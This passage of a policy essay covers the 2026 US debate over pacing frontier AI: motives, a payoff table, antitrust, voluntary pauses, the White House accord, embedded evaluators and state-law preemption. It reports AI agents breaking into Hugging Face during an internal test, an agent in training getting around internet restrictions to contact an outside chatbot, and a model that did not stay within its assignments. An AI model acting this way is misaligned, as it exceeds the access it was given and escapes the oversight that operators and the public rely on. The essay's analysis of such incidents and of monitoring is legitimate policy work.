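Sacks told CBS News that it made no sense for Amodei to run a frontier AI company if he thought frontier AI would end humanity. Amodei's long-standing answer, which he repeats in his second essay, is that others would build the technology anyway and that a careful company in the lead can push the rest to be careful. He writes that Anthropic has given up revenue several times for its mission and would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. His position is consistent, but it is also convenient for someone who wants to keep building AI, and he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole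 field.

### Trump's "hoax" and Johnson's explanation

Trump made the broadest accusation. On September 14 he wrote that AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX," and compared the fear to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He also described a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and said that only China was happy about it, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) connects these posts to his Silicon Valley allies' belief that the panic was manufactured.

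A hoax is a deliberate deception, and Trump offered no evidence of one. Stan (2026), in *‘I am the Hoax Buster’*, notes that Trump also said Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but did not say where Xi had announced this. China did not publicly welcome the proposed slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, attacking Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

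Johnson told reporters the next day that Trump meant "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years," as quoted in Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. He thought the media and social media had "spun up" a catastrophe, as they had before. On this gentler reading, Trump was disagreeing with a prediction rather than accusing anyone of lying, and a reasonable person can hold Johnson's view.

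Johnson's prediction that everyone will be alive in 2036 doesn't contradict what Coxon and Hubinger said. Coxon put the chance of human extinction within the decade at 10 percent, and Hubinger put it somewhat higher, so both thought that people would probably survive. If Johnson turns out to be right, that won't show that there was no risk.

### Accusations against the opponents of regulation

People who oppose AI rules also have money at stake. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called the risks overblown, and his company would lose sales if its customers stopped training larger models. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI startups, says Biden officials told him not to fund them because AI would be left to two or three big companies working with the government. If his account is accurate, it supports the fear of regulatory capture, but it also means he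 had a financial reason to fight such a policy whether or not it made AI safer.

Sacks has faced the same charge. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he held hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI while advising Trump on the subject. Sacks denied any conflict of interest, and the White House had given him ethics waivers. His investments don't show that he is wrong about testing queues or METR's donors, just as Anthropic's interests don't show that its models are safe.

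OpenAI's critics accuse it of using the courts to intimidate them. In 2025, while fighting Elon Musk's lawsuit challenging its plan to become a more conventional business, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena demanding his private messages about SB 53, the California safety law that Encode was supporting. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext.

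Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had chosen to support Musk's side in court. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group and whether Musk was involved, and that subpoenas were a normal way to find out. Encode had filed a brief in the case, so questions about its ties to Musk were fair, but messages about a California bill have little to do with that lawsuit. The explanation is even weaker for the Midas Project, a small watchdog group that was also subpoenaed but had filed no such brief. Whatever OpenAI intended, responding to a demand like this can take up a lot of a small nonprofit's time and lead to large legal fees. In 2026, Calvin told Politico that OpenAI's support for mandatory audits in Illinois had pleasantly surprised him.

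The government can punish a company severely. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon and tried to label it a security risk. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures and found that they were probably retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. But in April, an appeals court in Washington left a related order in force.

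That dispute was about military contracts rather than warnings of catastrophe, so it doesn't prove that the government punishes people for talking about AI safety. But Anthropic had learned from it, months before Amodei's September essay, that disagreeing with this administration in public could hurt its business. On September 14 Trump boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. A company that wanted only to please the government and sell its shares would have had good reason to say less.

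### When a motive matters

A bad motive makes a person's word weaker evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI development is seriously dangerous, and then hears a warning from an AI company. If the company would give that warning 90 percent of the time when the danger was real and 10 percent of the time when it wasn't, the estimate should rise to 50 percent. If the company had commercial reasons to give the warning 60 percent of the time even without any danger, the estimate should rise only to about 14 percent. If it would give the warning equally often in both cases, the estimate should stay at 10 percent rather than fall, because the warning would not be evidence of either danger or safety.

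Some of the evidence doesn't depend on trusting the companies. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, regardless of what Amodei hoped to gain by writing about it. Similarly, the large Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection in 1906 because it helped them export, and they got taxpayers to pay for it, as Malone News recounts. The country still needed inspectors, because many of their plants were filthy.

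Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, distrusts the AI companies as much as Sacks does but draws the opposite conclusion. "We can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say," she said in a statement quoted by Truthout, but she agrees with them that the technology is dangerous. She wants Congress to pass strict rules and get its advice elsewhere. Sacks's own post also implies some real danger. He argued that the companies had selfish reasons to slow down because they could owe enormous damages if their products enabled a major cyberattack. They would have little to fear from such lawsuits if their models couldn't help cause an attack.

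Motives matter most when outsiders can't check a claim. Only the companies know what their unreleased models can do, and Sacks admitted, "I don't see what you see in the lab." Motives also matter when companies help write a law, because small changes in wording can decide which competitors it covers and who picks the evaluators. Congress should consider Anthropic's motives when it reads the company's draft, and an investor's motives when it weighs his or her prediction that testing will take years. Congress could rely less on anyone's good faith if it gave government testers access to unreleased models and let them publish their findings.

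## Can the companies slow down without a law?

On September 12 Amodei wrote that AI companies must "pace the frontier," and Altman agreed. The next day David Sacks told them to "go ahead." He thought developers who fear their own models can build them more slowly whenever they like. If he is right, Congress has much less reason to hurry, and the country can rely on self-policing, in which companies voluntarily adopt and enforce their own safety measures.

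### Sacks's case that no permission is needed

"You guys are the frontier," Sacks wrote in his post, which Townhall quotes almost in full. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly, measured by market share, revenue growth and model capability, and that by their own account their lead was growing because AI now helped to build better AI. He said he would support them if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down. But he objected that in return they seemed to want relief from antitrust law, a government approval process, and evaluators who would also police companies behind the frontier.

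Sacks thought the companies already had reasons to be careful. They might owe damages after a cyberattack, and they could lose customers, who avoid models that behave unpredictably. He wrote that after the break-in at Hugging Face, it was "simply good business" to trade "some raw power for reliability and predictability." The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* also quotes his argument that a slowdown would leave time for a better discussion of regulation. But he thought it would look like "blackmail of the public and the political system" if the companies demanded their preferred rules first.

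Meta's leaders took a similar view. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, Mark Zuckerberg said developers have a strong incentive to fix their models' behavior because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, could become "the gating factor for scaling."

No law requires a company to train or release a model, so Sacks is right that each can slow down on its own. His advice is harder to reconcile with his warnings about China, since a voluntary delay shrinks the American lead as much as a compulsory one of the same length. He could answer that a company can end its own pause in a day, while Congress might take years to repeal a bad law.

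His point about liability doesn't account for internal testing. Product liability applies to products that a company supplies to others, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. About 95 percent of them used an unreleased research model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. American courts also haven't settled whether software counts as a product. Hugging Face might sue OpenAI for negligence instead, but it would have to prove that OpenAI had been careless.

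From December 9, EU law will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will not have to prove that the maker was at fault. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) compares this to the liability Sacks wants. But the European rules compensate only individuals, so a company such as Hugging Face could not claim under them. The EU also applies them alongside its AI Act, whereas Sacks wants liability to make an approval process unnecessary.

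### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He later came to favor slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the July break-in. He estimated that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He judged that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

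He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they could check its training and safety practices and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, although it would be hard to check that the other side was complying.

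Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei wrote that some forms of the second step would "require government support" because they were "legally challenging." But in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he said that laws take time and that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime.

Altman promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Musk's support was narrower. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. That would protect customers, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

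By November, Amodei was asking Congress for more. His second essay outlines a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable." In a passage quoted by thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he replies directly to Sacks that liability should remain in force but can't ensure safety alone, and that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

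### Why one company may not slow down alone

A small example with invented figures shows why two careful companies might both keep racing. Suppose two firms earn $50 billion each if they stay level. If one races while the other paces itself, the racer earns $80 billion and the other earns $10 billion. A racing firm has a 17.5 percent chance of causing a major accident, and a pacing firm has a 2.5 percent chance. An accident costs both firms $100 billion, whoever caused it, because the public loses trust in the whole industry. The table shows each firm's expected earnings, in billions of dollars, after accident costs.

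| | Firm B paces | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A paces | A: 45, B: 45 | A: −10, B: 60 |
| Firm A races | A: 60, B: −10 | A: 15, B: 15 |

If B slows down, A earns 60 by racing and 45 by slowing down. If B races, A earns 15 by racing and loses 10 by slowing down. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and earn 15 each, although each would earn 45 if both slowed down.

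The result depends on whether racing brings in more than it loses through accidents. Racing adds 15 percentage points to the chance of an accident. That added risk costs the racing firm $15 billion on average, but racing brings in an extra $30 billion or $40 billion. If customers distrusted fast developers so much that the racer earned only $60 billion and the cautious firm earned $40 billion, racing would bring in just $10 billion more, which is less than the $15 billion loss. Both firms would then slow down without a law, as Sacks and Zuckerberg expect.

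Large damages could have the same effect. If courts made the firm that caused an accident pay another $200 billion, racing would add $45 billion to its expected costs, more than it could gain. But a firm can't pay more than it has, so the threat of damages is weakest for the worst disasters. Customers can't judge most of what a company does with a model before release, because they don't see it.

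A secure lead would also change a company's incentives, because the company could slow down and keep its customers. By Sacks's description, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has such a lead. If the two are far ahead of everyone else, they can slow down together, but either could lose customers to the other by slowing down alone.

Unlike the firms in the table, real companies also choose again every few months. Each might hold back as long as it could see its rival doing the same, and race only if the rival did. Embedded evaluators could make this possible by confirming that each company was keeping its word. Amodei also relies on competition for employees. He says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This works best for practices that cost companies little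 to copy, unlike a long delay in training.

### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that slows down on its own doesn't violate the Act, but competitors who agree to slow down together might, because they would be limiting what they produce. Sacks wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the two companies "to agree not to build it." If he meant an agreement between them, he was recommending a deal that might violate the Act.

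Good intentions may not protect the companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told Clubic that the way the AI companies described their plans had put them in a difficult position. He said they could have proposed joint safety protocols that led to slower releases.

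Other lawyers think antitrust law leaves companies more room to cooperate on safety. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and a former senior official in the same division, warns that companies could get into trouble by agreeing *not* to adopt safety measures. European regulators fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean up emissions beyond what the law required.

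AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, criticized the request. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who runs the antitrust division, thought existing law could allow companies to cooperate on safety and offered to meet with any laboratory that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who held that job under Biden, also said that genuine safety work needs no exemption.

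The officials' reassurance applies mainly to sharing technical information. Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies exchange details of cyber threats and defenses. But according to Mondaq, the statement doesn't necessarily cover the pace of development, which Amodei wanted permission to discuss, or the timing of releases. Holland & Knight add that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures only partial protection.

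Friendly officials can't stop private lawsuits either. Within eight days of Amodei's essay, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination on pace would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. The consumers will have to prove there was an agreement, and praising a rival's essay is weak evidence of one. But plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, so the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from talking to each other about pace.

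The companies could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose another way to organize safety talks. The question was still open on November 17, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law was enough.

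Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by setting the same limit on pace for every developer. Companies that obey a law are not making an agreement with one another, so they would need no exemption. The antitrust problem is therefore a reason to legislate, if a limit on pace is worth having.

### What the companies did

Both leading companies stopped some work in 2026 without a government order. Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success.

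| Company | What it stopped | Whether it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Yes, after two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Yes, on August 28 |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training | The training pause lasted several weeks, by Anthropic's account; unclear for the evaluations |
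| OpenAI, September | All other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models | No end date; unclear in early December |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced at the time |
| Anthropic, by November | Training of its next model, delayed by at least six weeks | Unclear in early December |

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence for Sacks's view. The company dropped the release after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its assignments, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI gave up sales to avoid releasing a model it could not control, as Sacks said a sensible business would.

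The other OpenAI pauses are less reassuring because they followed failures. On September 20, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI had judged its safeguards good enough to resume, but it evidently reconsidered and said it would restart the paused work only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It did not need an outsider to confirm that judgment, and it had no obligation to announce a restart.

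OpenAI's executives had also dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems, according to a New York Times report described in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The day that report appeared, Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions." The delay may spare the company some pressure from shareholders, but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

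Anthropic's record fits the payoff table closely. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it must add as its models become more capable. Until February 2026, the policy included a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were missing, the strongest such promise any of the companies had made. Semafor reported that under a new version, which took effect on February 24, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

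Anthropic's later six-week delay doesn't contradict this. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race by September. A company in the lead can delay somewhat without losing its position, so the delay is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if it fell behind. Karpf also asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

Embedded evaluators are the most concrete change. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.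 Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute them publicly.

The terms had to be negotiated. Reuters had reported that same week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, because they feared leaking trade secrets. Other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit checking Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risks, still needed the company's approval to publish. Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, considers the commitment excellent but doubts that the access fully matches an employee's. He also thinks that a company willing to ignore the purpose of a risk report could easily meet its literal requirements.

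### What the administration did instead of legislating

On June 1, Trump issued an order inviting companies to let the government test their models' hacking abilities, according to Khan (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Security and Technology. The administration added a voluntary security review in early August, but there is little public evidence of what it has achieved. AP's December 4 overview of AI policy described the accord that followed but did not mention the review.

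Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Trump had begun using "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, and that day he ordered federal agencies to do the same. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as the company's signatory, while AP names Altman, who gave a speech at OpenAI's conference that day.

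The one-page accord calls for four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, partly to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, an outside auditor or evaluator would check it again, and an independent board committee would make sure the company fixed any problems.

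The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. But each can choose its own evaluator, and the signatories set no shared testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord includes no deadlines or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding." It might still have some legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission could in principle treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. The accord does not settle whether Congress should later turn the measures into law.

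Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility," while Amodei called the accord only "a start." More than two weeks before the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so it matters more for how it might influence Google, Meta and xAI. Anthropic cited the accord when announcing the METR arrangement, but that arrangement also fulfilled Amodei's earlier pledge.

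On October 4 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. The force was to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Consulting them doesn't give Clayton the power to inspect a model or hold back its release. That power would have to come from existing law or a new statute.

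The Justice Department then set up a task force to work with Clayton. It announced the group on November 5, and Woodward co-leads it, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and advises on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation," according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It mainly targets foreign governments, criminals and fraudulent companies that misuse AI, rather than developers that lose control of their own models while trying to follow the rules.

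### How to tell whether self-policing works

A year without a major accident would be only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly chance of an accident were 10 percent, the country would still have a 90 percent chance of getting through 2027 without one, not much lower than the 99 percent chance it would have if the yearly risk were 1 percent.

Companies' behavior when caution is expensive is better evidence. Self-policing would look much stronger if a company delayed an important model because an outside evaluator objected, and kept to the delay while a rival released a competing model. It would also help if companies published their conditions for ending a pause and let evaluators confirm that those conditions had been met. All six signatories could name their evaluators and board committees now, at almost no cost.

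Signs of failure would be just as visible. A company might release a model over its evaluator's objections, or replace an evaluator who criticized it. It might weaken a safety commitment after losing its lead, as Anthropic's policy now allows. Victims might again discover a break-in before the developer does. Congress would learn of some of these events only if evaluators were free to publish or the law required companies to report them.

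## The fight over state AI laws

Supporters of the competitiveness argument used it against state laws more than a year before Johnson used it against an emergency session. States were an obvious target because they had passed AI laws and Congress had not. They enacted 145 in 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before, according to a count by the tracking firm MultiState that S&P Global cites. Many Republicans wanted Congress to preempt these laws (displace them with a federal rule), but it had not preempted any by early December 2026. However, Colorado had weakened its main AI law and a Utah bill had failed while the Trump administration was fighting both measures.

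### One rule or fifty

Trump argued for a single national set of rules in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that American companies must be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation" to win the AI race, and that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for startups. He also accused some states of regulating business beyond their borders.

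In January 2026, several advocacy groups warned Congress in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* that a few states could end up setting "de facto national standards." This is a fair complaint about democracy as well as cost, since people in Ohio can't vote out the California legislators whose rules shape the products they use. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told a House subcommittee that "unneighborly" state laws could stall AI development while America's rivals pushed ahead.

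The burden of differing state laws depends on whether they conflict. A company can't comply with both laws if one requires what the other forbids, but the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois mostly differ in strictness. California gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). A company that always meets the shorter deadline will usually satisfy all three laws. The laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which few startups could afford. The argument about small firms is stronger against state rules on hiring software or chatbots, which can apply to companies of any size.

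Opponents of preemption reply that Congress has passed nothing to replace the state laws that would be removed. Brad Carson, a former Democratic representative who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." If Congress replaced a state audit with an equally good federal one, companies would answer to fewer regulators and the public would lose little. If Congress removed the audit without replacing it, preemption would be deregulation, and its supporters would have to show that the state law was doing more harm than good. Competition with China is not enough to show this, because California's law has not visibly slowed the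 leading companies' releases.

### The $600 billion estimate

The best-known estimate of what state AI laws cost comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive notes. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government from 2026 through 2035, with $39 billion coming from cheaper contracts and $561 billion from higher tax receipts.

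For the contracts, Wagener started with the $1.3 trillion that the government might spend on consultants, accountants and other professional services over the decade. CCIA's own research found that workers who use AI are 15 percent more productive. Wagener assumed that uniform rules would raise AI adoption by 20 percent, took 20 percent of 15 percent, and got a saving of 3 percent, or $39 billion. That calculation works only if an additional 20 percent of all workers start using AI. If 40 percent already use it and their number grows by 20 percent, only 8 percent of all workers are new users, and the saving falls to about $16 billion.

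The tax estimate has a much bigger problem. Wagener used a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year, and assumed the government would collect 17.3 percent of the extra output. But the forecast, as Knowledge at Wharton describes it, is for the effect of AI itself. Wagener attributed the entire gain to preemption, which would be correct only if AI added nothing to the economy while states kept their laws.

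Wagener's own 20 percent assumption gives a more reasonable figure. If preemption made the gain from AI 20 percent larger, it would bring in about $112 billion in extra taxes, and the total saving would be about $150 billion. Even that is a guess, because he offered no measurement of how much state laws reduce adoption.

Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had put the benefit at no more than $269 billion. The later estimate is more than twice as large, although it uses a forecast of slower AI-driven growth. It rose mainly because he now let each year's gain in output carry over into the following years, and what states had done in between had little to do with it.

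Tax receipts also may not rise in step with GDP. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that Yale researchers found federal revenue in 2030 will barely change if AI speeds up growth only slightly. Wagener expected an extra $47 billion that year. He also left out any harm that state laws might prevent. Compliance costs money, so preemption could save some, but Congress should not base a budget on this estimate.

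### Two attempts in Congress

Federal law overrides state law under the Constitution, so Congress has the clearest power to preempt state AI laws. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. With few exceptions, it would have barred states from enforcing any law that limited or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions.

Republican leaders chose the budget bill because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate, but its provisions had to concern federal taxes or spending. After the Senate's parliamentarian raised concerns, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium more closely to federal broadband grants. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, argued that a state with AI laws could lose more than its share of $500 million in new money, because the text probably put funding from the whole $42.5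 billion program at risk.

Negotiators cut the ban to five years, but the compromise failed, and the Senate removed the moratorium on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1. State lawmakers from both parties, attorneys general and consumer advocates had fought it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The vote overstates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. The moratorium would have bound every state, but it never became law.

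That fall, supporters tried to put a similar ban into the annual defense bill. S&P Global (2025) reported that Trump, Cruz and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce backed the idea. During the negotiations, CCIA published its $600 billion estimate, and the Institute for Law & AI concluded that a moratorium would need substantive federal AI rules attached to have a realistic chance. Congress left preemption out of the final bill.

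### What the administration could do alone

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order could not cancel a state law or excuse a company from obeying one, so it relied on lawsuits, money and federal agencies. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected within days that the order could not override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

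Trump's executive order created a task force in the Justice Department whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. One argument Trump suggested is that such laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs. Nearly all the affected farms were in other states, but the law treated California's own farmers the same way. States could similarly defend AI laws that treat in-state and out-of-state developers equally.

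The order also directed the Commerce Department to deny some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. The money at risk was what states had left after paying to build networks, about $21 billion according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). That averages about $375 million for each of the 56 states and territories in the program. The condition pressures states without preempting their laws, since a state could keep its AI law and give up the money.

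Its legal basis is doubtful. Lawfare explains that the administration relies on clauses about whether a state's planned use of the money is in the public interest. Congress wrote those clauses for a broadband program in 2021, and they don't mention AI. Courts generally expect Congress to state conditions on federal grants clearly. The department was supposed to publish its guidance by March 11, 2026, but postponed it. On June 11, members of Congress complained in a letter that states still lacked the guidance they needed to plan (Office of Rep. McClain Delaney, 2026).

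On March 20 the White House published the legislative framework that House Republican leaders welcomed. It called for a "minimally burdensome national standard," a phrase from Trump's order. The framework was a recommendation to Congress and had no legal force. The order barred it from proposing to preempt lawful state rules on child safety, most state rules on data centers, or rules on a state's own purchase and use of AI.

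The Federal Trade Commission (2026) acted last, almost four months after the order's deadline. On July 1, it asked for public comment on a proposed policy statement. The commission argued that a company that secretly steers its model's answers toward an ideological goal may be violating the federal ban on deceptive business practices. If a state law forces a company to do this, the commission argued, federal law implicitly preempts the state law to the extent that the two conflict.

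A policy statement explains how an agency intends to enforce existing law, and courts don't have to accept it. This one was still a proposal in late November. In its comments, EPIC (2026) argued that the commission has no authority to preempt state laws and had not shown why obeying one would deceive anybody. A company could also obey both state and federal law by telling its users how it adjusts its model's answers, since the commission objected to *undisclosed* goals. The commission's theory would do little against laws that require safety plans or incident reports, because they don't regulate a model's answers.

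### What the pressure achieved in Colorado and Utah

The commission's main example, a 2024 Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring, was out of date before the commission voted. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the law. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC said the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements."

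The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado without winning a case. But Polis had expressed doubts about the law when he signed it, and the legislature had already postponed it in 2025, so the lawsuits may only have made the state back away from it sooner.

Utah is a clearer example of federal pressure. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who once worked at Google, proposed HB 286, a frontier AI bill, in the 2026 session. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that minors could be expected to use would also have needed a child protection plan. The bill would have let whistleblowers sue over retaliation.

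On February 12, the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable." The bill had cleared a House committee unanimously but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Republican legislators had an obvious reason to avoid a fight with a Republican President, particularly with broadband money at stake, though the letter had no legal force and state bills often die for lack of time.

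The White House called the bill unfixable, which also ruled out asking Utah to keep only the child protection plan, even though Trump's own order promised to respect state law on child protection. Some Republicans in Utah did not defer to Washington. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. That month, he and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states, signed a letter opposing the preemption clause in a new draft bill in Congress.

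### From a three-year freeze to a federal floor

That draft was the Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4. It paired preemption with safety duties, as the Institute for Law & AI had expected any serious attempt to do. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but they could still have regulated how people use AI after its release.

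Reports disagreed about whether the draft would override the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not, while the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* said it could. The draft's wording supports DLA Piper's reading, since it covered existing laws as well as new ones, and those three laws largely concern development. Trahan's office said the three laws would be "federalized," with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version.

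When Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, they replaced that clause with Section 9(b). The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives has no end date, so the preemption would last until Congress repealed it, though some accounts still attach the three-year limit to the new bill. The preemption would also cover fewer subjects. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all limited to catastrophic risk: risk disclosure, outside audits, and incident reporting to governments.

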